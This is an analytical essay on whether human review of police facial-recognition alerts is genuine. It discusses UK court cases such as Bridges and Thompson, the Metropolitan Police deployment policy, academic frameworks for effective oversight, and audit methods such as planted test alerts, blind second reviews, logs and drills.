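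The Court of Appeal held that the human check did not satisfy this duty, because the duty concerns how a public body makes its policy and the officers were only checking individual results. The judges added that people make mistakes too, especially when they identify someone they have never seen before, which is why judges warn juries about identification evidence. The check also did not address Bridges's main complaint, that the force had not found out whether its software was biased. The court did not find that the software was biased or that the officers' checks were useless.

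The force had analysed 290 alerts to try to show that there was no problem. Of these, 124 were false alerts for men and 84 for women. But nobody knew how many men and women had walked past. If half the crowd were women, the software wrongly flagged a woman about two-thirds as often as a man. If only a quarter were, it wrongly flagged a woman about twice as often. The force couldn't recover the missing figures because the software, to protect privacy, had deleted the faces of everyone it did not match. The force therefore needed a separate test to check for discrimination, because it couldn't do so with data from live use.

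The Metropolitan Police later commissioned one from the National Physical Laboratory, which completed it in 2023. According to evidence that nobody challenged in the 2026 case, the laboratory found no statistically significant differences in accuracy by race or gender. It also found that larger watchlists produced many more false alerts. At a threshold of 0.6, the system falsely flagged about one person in 60,000 with a watchlist of 1,000, but one in 6,000 with a watchlist of 10,000. An officer could not have discovered these error patterns by looking at a single alert.

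The force's live results suggest that an institution can substantially reduce false alerts by changing a setting. It raised the threshold from 0.6 to 0.62 and then 0.64 in July 2024. Between January and 10 September that year, 2.1 percent of alerts were false. At that rate, nine or ten of the 453 alerts in the rest of the year would have been false, but none were. Other things may have changed too, and a higher threshold will miss more wanted people. Still, even very careful review of the photographs is unlikely to have helped as much.

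The 2025 figures are less favourable to the reviewers. There were 12 false alerts from January to 10 October, and Holgate and Farbey record that four led to no contact with the person flagged. Officers approached someone after the other eight, so the reviewers caught at most a third of the errors, and possibly fewer, because some of the four people may have walked away. Eight mistaken approaches in nine months is few for a force that scans millions of faces a year. This is good evidence for the institutional argument, because most of the credit belongs to whatever kept false alerts rare, not to the officers who checked them.

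### Shaun Thompson and the new policy

In Thompson's case, the reviewers did not stop the error in time. He had just finished a shift with Street Fathers, a group that works with young people affected by violence, when the cameras near London Bridge matched him with his brother. Ball (2026), in *Britain's Facial Recognition Boom Runs on Police Policy, Not Statute*, reports that officers told Thompson he was a wanted man. When he asked what for, they said that was what they were there to find out. A court had issued a warrant for his brother, who had allegedly breached bail after being accused of seriously injuring Thompson, so the police were questioning the alleged victim instead of the suspect. They let Thompson go after about half an hour, once they had checked his brother's record on the police computer and seen a picture of Thompson's passport on his phone.

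Three weeks later the force decided to review its policy. Thompson and Silkie Carlo, director of the campaign group Big Brother Watch, sued in May 2024, and the force then accepted that parts of the old policy were unclear. The case came to be about the replacement policy, dated 11 September 2024.

The new policy allows live facial recognition for only three purposes. Police may use it in places with high crime or where missing people are likely to be. They may also use it to protect important infrastructure, or public events where intelligence points to a likely threat to safety. Finally, they may use it where specific intelligence suggests a particular person on the watchlist will be present.

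The purpose then limits who can be on the watchlist. In a crime hotspot, the watchlist may include local suspects for the main types of crime committed there, suspects in serious crimes anywhere, people wanted by the courts, and people under certain court orders or public protection arrangements. It no longer includes the catch-all category from South Wales. The range of possible hotspot crimes is still wide, from theft and criminal damage to terrorism and immigration offences.

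To choose a hotspot, the force divides London into a fixed grid of hexagons, each 400 metres from corner to corner. It scores each hexagon on the number of crimes over three years, how harmful they were and how many days they occurred on, and gives some weight to the surrounding hexagons. A hexagon qualifies if its crime rate, or the rate at which crime is rising, is in the top quarter for that police command area. Because the grid is fixed, an officer can't draw a boundary around a street of his choice.

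The rule still lets the police use cameras in many places. A quarter of each area qualifies on crime rate, however safe the area is. Another quarter could qualify on rising crime if the two groups did not overlap, and the police may also put cameras on access routes within about 300 metres of a hotspot. The claimants submitted reports by a professor of operational research on how much of London the policy covered. The judges refused to admit them because the reach of a power doesn't determine whether the rules governing it are clear enough.

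An applicant must set out the case for each deployment in writing, with assessments of its effects on equality, data protection and the local community. A senior officer must refuse if less intrusive methods would achieve the same aim or if the intrusion outweighs the benefit. A chain of commanders then supervises the operation.

The High Court's *Press Summary* (2026) explains why the policy passed. Officers must satisfy all of the policy's limits on purpose, people and place. The claimants objected that the police could pick a hotspot partly by "operational experience", which sounded like the hunches in *Gillan*. The judges took the phrase to mean the organisation's accumulated evidence, not one officer's instincts. They also rejected the claim that the police could go wherever there was a crowd, because the number of passers-by is not one of the criteria and some busy places don't qualify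 as hotspots while some quiet ones do.

The new rules on whom police can look for and where would probably not have spared Thompson. His brother was wanted by a court and could have been on the watchlist under the new policy too, and the area around London Bridge might have qualified as a hotspot. The higher threshold might have prevented the alert, but the match was close. If the alert had still occurred, police could have followed the rules on people and places and still stopped the wrong brother unless the officers reviewing the match caught the error.

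### What the 2026 ruling left undecided

The High Court ruled only on the new written policy. It did not assess the officers' review of Thompson's match or the old policy under which they stopped him. Nobody argued that the new policy breached data protection law, so the judges had no reason to say whether an engagement officer's check counts as meaningful human involvement.

The claimants did not argue that the policy was disproportionate either, so the judges could find that it defined its offence categories clearly without deciding whether the police needed such a long list. The claimants also did not bring a challenge under the public sector equality duty, which had been one of Bridges's successful arguments. Oswald, Jorgensen and colleagues point out that the judges identified five issues that the claimants had not set out precisely enough in their pleadings.

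William Page, writing for the legal blog Inforrm, points out two further gaps. The claimants noticed that two watchlists were exactly the same size and suspected that the force had reused one in a different place. The judges accepted that this might have happened, but how officers applied the policy was outside the case. They also declined to consider permanent cameras, such as those on trial in Croydon, because that would have meant speculating about the future.

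Thompson has said he intends to appeal. The Home Office's consultation on a new police biometrics law closed in February 2026. Until Parliament passes such a law, the ruling supports a force that has detailed rules about purpose, people and place, but the force could not fairly cite it as proof that its reviewers are competent.

### Approval before a protest

Facial recognition can keep people away from a protest even if it produces no false alerts. Carlo has avoided protests and public events because of the cameras. Even a perfect reviewer can't help people who stay at home, because the cameras never scan them. Only someone who decides beforehand whether to use the cameras can protect them, so prior approval matters more here than the review of matches.

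Under Metropolitan Police policy, an authorising officer must consider whether the cameras would discourage people from taking part in a lawful assembly, including when a march passes through a crime hotspot. The High Court treated this assessment, and the possibility of refusing or changing a deployment, as a real safeguard.

Ball reports that less than a month after the judgment, the force used live facial recognition while policing the far-right "Unite the Kingdom" rally in central London. An officer could have had good reasons to approve it, since a large rally may attract people wanted for violence. But the officer who weighed the marchers' freedom against police needs worked for the police. A marcher who disagreed with the decision would have had to go to court, probably after the march.

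An independent decision beforehand would be a stronger check, but the law does not currently require one for overt facial recognition. In *Bridges*, the Information Commissioner relied on an EU ruling that called for review by a court or independent body before the authorities could obtain retained communications data. The Court of Appeal distinguished that ruling, partly because it concerned covert surveillance and EU law.

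Gikay (2026), in *Response to the UK Government's Consultation on New Legal Framework*, opposes bans and moratoria on police facial recognition but proposes that an independent body authorise deployments that need particular scrutiny, while the police continue to approve the rest. Deployments at protests would be an obvious candidate for outside approval. He also wants a regulator that can enforce standards and a single place for people to complain and seek redress. Under his plan, Parliament would set general rules and safeguards, and the detailed rules would go in regulations, codes and local policies so that they could change with the technology.

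### Ben Green's alternative

The Metropolitan Police policy still relies on an officer to judge each alert, and it does not require the force to prove that officers can do this well. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2022) argues that governments should have to prove this before they use a system. He examined 41 documents from around the world, including laws, bills, official guidance, and manuals and court rulings on American risk scores. Twenty restricted decisions made solely by machines, fourteen stressed the discretion of the human decision-maker, and seven called for "meaningful" human input. The survey shows what governments expect the human to achieve, but not how common such policies are, because he chose documents that discussed human oversight.

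Green's main criticism is that people generally can't do what these policies ask of them. They follow bad advice from algorithms and reject good advice. American judges, for example, often overrode recommendations to release defendants before trial and detained them instead. Several studies also found that judges were harsher on black defendants than on white defendants with the same risk score. But staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, who used a risk score to decide which reports of child neglect to investigate, overrode many of its errors.

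The evidence about judges applies only partly to face recognition, because an officer who rejects a face match can only spare someone a stop, while overriding a score can let a judge jail someone the system would have released.

Green also argues that ineffective oversight makes bad systems look acceptable. Once a policy says that a person is in charge, an agency can adopt a doubtful algorithm and blame that person when the algorithm fails. All ten documents on the American risk scores emphasised human discretion, and the Indiana Supreme Court relied on judges' discretion when it allowed such scores in sentencing. The criticism also fits the High Court's 2019 reasoning about South Wales, where the court treated the officer's check as a reason to worry less about biased software. The Court of Appeal later corrected this.

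Green would replace the general promise of human oversight with a two-stage process. An agency would first have to explain in writing why an algorithm is suitable for the decision, and give evidence that any human oversight works and that the algorithm improves people's decisions. It would then publish this justification and could not use the system until the public had reviewed and approved it through a democratic process. Adding a reviewer would not make a system acceptable if it violated fundamental rights or was untrustworthy.

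Green's proposal would require a police force to publish evidence of how accurate its live facial recognition software is and how many false matches its officers catch. It would also require a public decision on whether to use the cameras, which the force's internal approvals do not provide.

### When the institution is the weak reviewer

Institutional review can be nominal too. South Wales Police had an equality assessment, a data protection assessment and a written operating procedure. The High Court was broadly satisfied with the assessments, but the Court of Appeal found that the force had breached its equality duty and that its data protection assessment was legally deficient. A national advisory board also included police, the Home Office and regulators, but by the time of the appeal one member, the Surveillance Camera Commissioner, was in dispute with the Home Secretary over what the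 board did. The Commissioner could encourage forces to follow the official code on surveillance cameras but could not enforce it.

A public vote could have similar weaknesses. An agency would write the case for its own system and might emphasise arrests over mistakes. Most voters will never be wrongly matched, so they may accept a risk that falls mainly on a few people. A force also couldn't sensibly ask the public to approve every new threshold. Gikay's division between a statute and more flexible rules would solve that problem, but it would leave some of the most influential choices in documents that few people read.

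Human judgement isn't always the better safeguard. Green cites the legal scholar Aziz Huq for the view that a general right to a human decision may be unwise. In some government tasks, algorithms have made more accurate and consistent predictions than officials. At Michigan's unemployment agency, however, findings of fraud were wrong far less often when a person had reviewed them. But adding human review can also weaken protection. If a police force had officers look through every face that its cameras had not matched, in case the software had missed someone, thousands of innocent passers-by would lose the protection of automatic deletion.

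Institutions are best at making up for a reviewer's lack of understanding. They can raise the match threshold, remove old warrants from the watchlist and test for bias, so that fewer mistakes reach the officer. They are less able to make up for a lack of authority, and can make it worse. An officer may hesitate to reject a match when senior colleagues have approved the operation and the policy is that officers will generally approach the person flagged.

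A committee cannot correct a mistaken stop while it is happening. When officers stopped Thompson near London Bridge, they needed to check his brother's record and his own identification before threatening him with arrest. A rule requiring both checks before officers asked for fingerprints would have helped him more than a better map of crime hotspots.

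## How to test whether human review is genuine

To produce the evidence Green wants, a police force would need a way to count the false matches its officers catch, and a court or regulator would need to know which figures to trust. An auditor can't directly observe a reviewer's authority, current understanding or power to intervene, but can watch what reviewers do when the machine is wrong and the auditor already knows the right answer.

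### Four conditions for an effective reviewer

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, take the main purpose of oversight to be reducing risk, and ask what a person needs in order to do that. They arrive at four conditions:

- Causal power means that the person can make a real difference to the system or its effects. A broken stop button doesn't provide it.
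- Epistemic access means that the person knows enough to recognise a risk and choose an action that would reduce it.
- Self-control means that the person can decide on any available course of action and follow it through. Someone who is exhausted, or whose job is too dull for anyone to keep paying attention, lacks it.
- Fitting intentions mean that the person wants to do the job properly.

They hold that someone who meets the first three conditions is morally responsible for reducing the risk, but they warn against equating this with legal responsibility. An American detective could meet all three and still be immune from damages.

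Epistemic access is close to current understanding. Causal power covers both the power to intervene and the practical side of authority, since an officer whose refusals everyone ignores has neither. Self-control has no single counterpart among the three criteria, because lacking it can undermine more than one of them. A guard whose mind wanders stops noticing errors, and an officer who notices an error may be unable to bring himself to reject the match even though he is allowed to.

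The three criteria leave out intentions. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a paper from the European Data Protection Supervisor, which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, uses Australia's Robodebt scheme to show why intentions matter. Staff were responsible for checking the automated debt notices and could in theory override them. But managers cared more about the number of notices than their accuracy, and many staff processed them without proper review. The paper also describes experiments in which 1,400 professionals in hiring and lending were no more likely to follow fair recommendations than unfair ones and tended to put their employer's interests ahead of fairness.

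The AI Act regulates what people do, and Sterz and colleagues find almost no direct equivalent in it of "fitting intentions", the requirement that a reviewer have suitable motives. An auditor can still check what the police force rewards. If officers earn praise for arrests but not for correctly rejecting a match, they have a reason to approve doubtful matches.

The four conditions also leave out one part of authority, the legal right to decide. An employee of the camera company in Florida might have met all four and still been unable to issue a valid citation. A court has to determine who holds that right by reading the statute, because no experiment can settle it.

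### Multiplying three chances

Suppose a system flags an innocent person. To prevent a wrongful stop, the reviewer has to notice the error, overrule the system and make the refusal take effect in time. The chance of success is:

chance of noticing × chance of overruling once noticed × chance that the refusal takes effect

If a reviewer notices 80 percent of wrongful alerts, overrules 70 percent of those, and prevents a wrongful stop in half of the cases they overrule, then out of 100 wrongful alerts the reviewer notices 80, overrules 56 and prevents 28 wrongful stops. A force that measured only how many errors its reviewers noticed could still truthfully say that they spotted 80 percent.

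The result cannot exceed the smallest of the three numbers. If the reviewer noticed every error, the overall chance would rise only to 0.35. If the reviewer also overruled the system every time, it would reach 0.5. If refusals took effect only 2 percent of the time, even the best-trained reviewer could prevent no more than 2 wrongful stops in 100. At Kenwood High School, the police came even though the alert had been cancelled, so the third number was zero.

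Improving the weakest stage helps most. Adding 0.1 to the chance of noticing raises the result from 0.28 to 0.315, while adding 0.1 to the chance that a refusal takes effect raises it to 0.336. A force that responds to every failure with more training may therefore be improving a stage where the gain is smaller.

The calculation is exact only if auditors measure each stage's chance of success among the cases that passed the previous stage. Measuring the three chances separately and multiplying the averages can give the wrong answer, because one cause may affect several stages. Sterz and colleagues point out that time pressure can damage both epistemic access and causal power. Suppose half of a force's alerts arrive at quiet times, when each stage succeeds 90 percent of the time, and half arrive in a rush, when each succeeds 30 percent of the time. Each stage averages 60 percent, and multiplying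 those averages gives about 22 percent, but the reviewers actually prevent about 38 percent of wrongful stops. During the rush, they prevent fewer than 3 percent.

A single safeguard can also raise one of the numbers and lower another. Officers who expect to explain their decisions may look more carefully, but if only rejections require a report, they may approve a match they believe is wrong.

The model counts only wrongful alerts, so a reviewer who rejected every alert would do very well at the first two stages while letting every wanted person go. It also leaves out people the system should have flagged but didn't. No court has said how high the overall chance must be. A chance of 0.28 might be tolerable for parking fines that motorists can easily contest, but it would be hard to defend for armed responses.

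### Why a rejection rate proves little

The easiest figure to collect is the share of the system's outputs that reviewers reject. Officers in Aventura rejected 30 to 35 percent of the images they saw. In the London trials, officers rejected 38 percent of alerts, but 14 of the 22 people they then stopped had been misidentified. A rejection rate doesn't show how many errors there were to find, or whether officers rejected the right alerts.

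Two reviewers who each receive 100 alerts, 30 of them wrong, can both have a rejection rate of 30 percent but catch different numbers of errors. One might reject exactly the 30 wrong alerts. The other might reject 30 at random, which on average would catch 9 of the errors, turn away 21 correct matches and let 21 wrong ones through.

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), an article on software security, proposes comparing the reviewer's override rate with the machine's measured error rate. It argues that someone who never overrides a machine known to make errors isn't reviewing. That doesn't follow when errors are rare and the reviewer has seen few alerts. If 1 percent of alerts are wrong, an officer who has seen 50 has about a 60 percent chance of having met no errors. After 500 alerts, that chance is below 1 percent, so suspicion would be reasonable if the officer had rejected none. The comparison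 also fails to detect a reviewer who rejects alerts at random at the same rate as the machine makes errors.

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) treats monitoring as a signal detection task, in which a person has to pick out evidence of a problem from everything else on the screen. Measuring performance in such a task requires both the share of wrong alerts and the share of correct alerts that the reviewer rejects. The careful reviewer rejects all of the wrong alerts and none of the correct ones. The random reviewer rejects 30 percent of each, which shows that the review adds nothing.

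Rejection rates are still worth collecting, because a sudden change may reveal a fault in the software or an order from a manager. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) recommends checking them alongside the reasons for rejection and the time spent on review. It warns that a high correction rate doesn't necessarily mean good oversight, and recommends that auditors also read individual cases. A force shouldn't turn the rate into a target, because officers told to reject 5 percent of alerts could reject every twentieth one without reviewing any of them.

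The number of complaints is no better a measure. People may stay silent because they don't know how to complain, fear the consequences or never learn that software decided their case.

### Planting errors among real cases

A better test is to plant alerts whose correct answers the auditor knows. Some X-ray security screeners already work with a version of this, called Threat Image Projection. The software inserts realistic images of fictional threats at unpredictable moments, then shows the screeners whether they found or missed them.

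Police could adapt the method to each system. For a retrospective face search, an auditor could submit a picture of a volunteer who isn't in the database. Every candidate the system returned would be wrong, and the auditor could see whether the detective names one anyway. For live facial recognition, volunteers could walk past the cameras while the system used a test watchlist containing photographs of people who look like them. A traffic office could add a photograph of a car making way for an ambulance to the images its staff review.

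The planted errors have to resemble the mistakes the software makes. Rejecting a match between a man of twenty and a man of seventy doesn't show that an officer could tell Shaun Thompson from his brother. The auditor should also plant correct matches, so that officers can't pass by rejecting everything. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* recommends guarding and rotating such test sets, since anyone who learns their contents can prepare for the test instead of the job. A planted gun alert must never reach armed police as if it were real.

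If officers catch all 100 planted errors, and the tests are independent, the auditor can say with 95 percent confidence that their miss rate is below about 3 percent. With a true miss rate of *p*, the chance of a perfect score is (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰, which equals 0.05 when *p* is about 0.0295. A perfect score on only 20 planted errors would put the miss rate below about 14 percent at the same confidence level.

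The same 100 tests provide little evidence about any one officer if 50 officers took two each. A team could also do well overall even if a few members approve everything, because the rest are excellent. But relying on real errors would take too long. At 12 false alerts a year, the Metropolitan Police would need more than eight years to collect 100, and by then it would probably have changed both the software and the staff.

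Testing may also improve the performance it measures. The EDPS cites research in which people who had experienced failures during training showed less automation bias. An officer who knows that some alerts are tests also has a reason to look at every alert. This is a good argument for continuous testing, but it means a force can't run one test, publish the score and rely on it for years.

### Second opinions, logs and drills

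A second reviewer can check cases in which nobody planted anything. In the simplest arrangement, the second reviewer confirms or challenges the first reviewer's decision, but knowing that decision may influence the second opinion. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) cites a study of 40 clinicians reading knee scans, in which automation bias accounted for 45.5 percent of the errors they made with AI assistance. A colleague's decision could mislead people in a similar way, so an auditor should ask the second reviewer to judge the case without seeing the first reviewer's decision.

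Article 14(5) of the AI Act adopts a version of this idea for remote biometric identification, which includes live facial recognition. It forbids acting on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. But the rule doesn't apply to policing, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate, so the exception covers some settings in which a mistaken match can lead to detention.

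Independent auditors should check a sample of rejections as well as approvals. Nobody could check the rejections in the London trials. Auditors should also use any available evidence besides the photographs, such as the identity documents that officers checked after a stop. Sampling finds most mistakes only after they have done harm. A small sample can also miss errors that fall on one group, so it would help to sample more heavily from the groups that the software confuses most often.

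Where time allows, reviewers can record their own judgement before they see the machine's. If Spanish officers rated a woman's risk before VioGén showed them its score, a high rate of agreement would be much better evidence that they were judging independently. This is harder with a live face match, because the alert reveals the machine's answer.

Logs can show whether a reviewer opened both images, how long the images were on screen and what other information was available. An approval recorded before the images loaded is almost conclusive evidence that nobody looked at them. A long review is weaker evidence that someone did, since an officer may have left the screen open while talking to a colleague. The force should compare review times with how long competent officers need to catch planted errors, and with the time available before the passer-by reaches the officers.

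A drill tests whether a reviewer's rejection takes effect. The reviewer rejects a planted alert, and the drill ends when the last person who could act on that alert has received the rejection. The share of drills in which the rejection arrives soon enough estimates the third number in the model. Some drills should take place at busy times and without warning to the recipients. At Kenwood, a drill might have revealed, without involving armed officers, that the principal could miss a cancellation.

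Authority is harder to test because officers may behave better while an auditor is watching. After a test with planted errors, the auditor can ask them privately which of the errors they approved had made them suspicious. If they doubted many but rejected few, training in face comparison won't solve the problem. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026), which calls empty review "fictional human oversight", recommends testing whether the organisation protects reviewers who exercise independent judgement. An auditor could start by finding out what happened to the last few officers who refused to approve a result.

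### The case for a checklist, and its limits

These tests are more expensive than a checklist. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) describes the choice between the two that enforcers of Article 14 will face. An auditor with a checklist might confirm that the reviewer has received training, has heard about automation bias and has a stop button. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) gives an example from hiring, with questions such as whether the interface is designed to reduce automation bias and whether more than one person oversees each case. A police force could answer yes to both questions even if two officers approved every alert without reading it.

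Experiments can show whether human review is genuine, but Langer and colleagues identify several difficulties with them. Article 14 requires a system's provider to enable reviewers to "remain aware" of automation bias, but there is no agreed way to measure that awareness. An officer who can define automation bias may still follow the machine. It is also sometimes unclear what counts as an error. An auditor can establish whether two photographs show the same man, but fairness has several definitions, and a system can't satisfy them all at once. Risk scores are hard to check for a different reason. If a man rated as high risk doesn't attack anyone, that may be because the police were watching him.

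Results may not transfer from one setting to another, and regulators haven't settled how often to repeat the tests. A software update or a change of staff could invalidate an old result. Langer and colleagues warn that without firm standards, an organisation could defend almost any arrangement afterwards as the best possible. Before the test begins, the force should therefore write down what would count as failure.

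They suggest combining the two methods, for example by running experiments when a checklist doesn't give a clear result. In policing, this would miss the worst cases, because nominal oversight can produce a very clear checklist result. It would be safer to use the checklist to reject systems that lack the basics, and then require experiments for any system that can lead to a stop or an arrest. A small council that uses cameras only to issue parking fines could reasonably do less.

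British courts can already ask whether human involvement was meaningful. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* overlooks this when it argues that, until the AI Act's high-risk duties begin in December 2027, only contracts are likely to settle whether a human fallback is real. But contracts do matter in practice, because a force can't plant test alerts or inspect detailed logs if its supplier's software doesn't allow it.

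The EDPS's list of twelve mistaken assumptions is a good guide to what an auditor should check, though the EDPS offers no legal interpretation. The two about the machine are that it will meet only the conditions its designers expected and that it will refer unusual cases to a person. A face search, for example, doesn't warn the detective when the culprit isn't in the database.

Seven of the assumptions are about people and machines working together. They are that automation doesn't influence human judgement, that a decision isn't automated if a person supervises it, that operators have the authority to decide, that people and machines do better together, that operators have the means to override the system, that explanations improve oversight, and that oversight can make up for a defective system. The last three are about the operators, whom organisations expect to know what to do, be capable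 of doing it and have appropriate intentions.

Poland's job centres show how the assumption about authority can fail. Between 2014 and 2019, an algorithm sorted unemployed people into three categories that determined how much help they received. Advisers were formally allowed to override it, so a checklist would have recorded that they had authority. But they had heavy workloads and little guidance, and some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides.

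A log showing that an officer read the software's explanation doesn't prove that the officer understood the case, because the explanation may have helped mislead them. In a 2021 experiment with 220 clinicians, those who received a bad antidepressant recommendation with a simple explanation chose treatments significantly less accurately.

### Reports written by ChatGPT

Written reasons are useful evidence of review only if they record what the reviewer saw and thought. In November 2025, Sara Ellis, a federal judge in Chicago, compared immigration agents' written reports with their body camera footage when she explained why she had restricted the force agents could use against protesters and journalists (Ellis, 2025, *Chicago Headline Club v. Noem*). One agent had written that protesters were "becoming increasingly hostile", but the video showed them simply standing at least thirty feet away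 when agents first used force.

In a footnote, Ellis added that at least one agent had asked ChatGPT to write a narrative for a report from a brief sentence and several images. She thought that agents who did this undermined their credibility, and that the practice might explain the inaccuracies. She didn't find that ChatGPT had written the report about the hostile protesters or say how common the practice was.

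The plaintiffs dropped the case after the operation in Chicago appeared to have ended, and in March 2026 the US Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit set aside her order against the agents in *Chicago Headline Club v. Noem*. The appeal judges called the order's factual and legal foundations "up for debate" and warned later courts not to adopt her findings without further analysis. They had not had the chance to decide whether she was right to disbelieve all the government's witnesses. Her footnote is still a good warning about how an officer can produce a record, but it isn't a precedent on AI-written reports.

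The agent wasn't reviewing an automated alert, but the same shortcut would make a reviewer's reasons nearly worthless. The Independent's *Judge's footnote on immigration agents using AI raises accuracy and privacy concerns* quotes the criminologist Ian Adams, who says that courts judge force largely from the perspective of the officer who used it. ChatGPT can't recover that perspective from one sentence and a few pictures. Similarly, an officer who had approved a face match without looking could ask a chatbot for reasons and get a convincing comparison of two jawlines. Written reasons used to be modest evidence of thought because somebody had to write them, but now an officer can generate them with a click.

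Records the system makes automatically are harder to invent afterwards. A force should keep the log of what the officer opened, any body-camera footage, and a short statement the officer recorded before learning whether the match was right. If software later turns that statement into a report, the force should keep the original statement and the instructions given to the software. Utah and California require police to label AI-written reports, but a court can't tell from a label alone which parts came from the officer. An Arizona court faced that difficulty when it released a drunk-driving suspect.

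The table lists evidence that a court, regulator or auditor could request, and signs that would justify rejecting a claim of genuine review even if the rest of the evidence supported the claim.

| Criterion | Evidence | Disqualifying sign |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | The law or delegation that lets the reviewer decide; the treatment of reviewers who refused; private answers about errors they doubted but approved | The law reserves the decision for someone else, or managers forbid or punish refusals |
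| Current understanding | Results on planted errors and planted correct alerts; blind second reviews; logs of what the reviewer opened and for how long | The reviewer approves wrong alerts as readily as correct ones, or routinely approves them before opening the evidence |
| Power to intervene | Timed drills that follow a refusal to the last person who could act on the alert | Refusals usually arrive too late, or people can act on a rejected alert without any new evidence |
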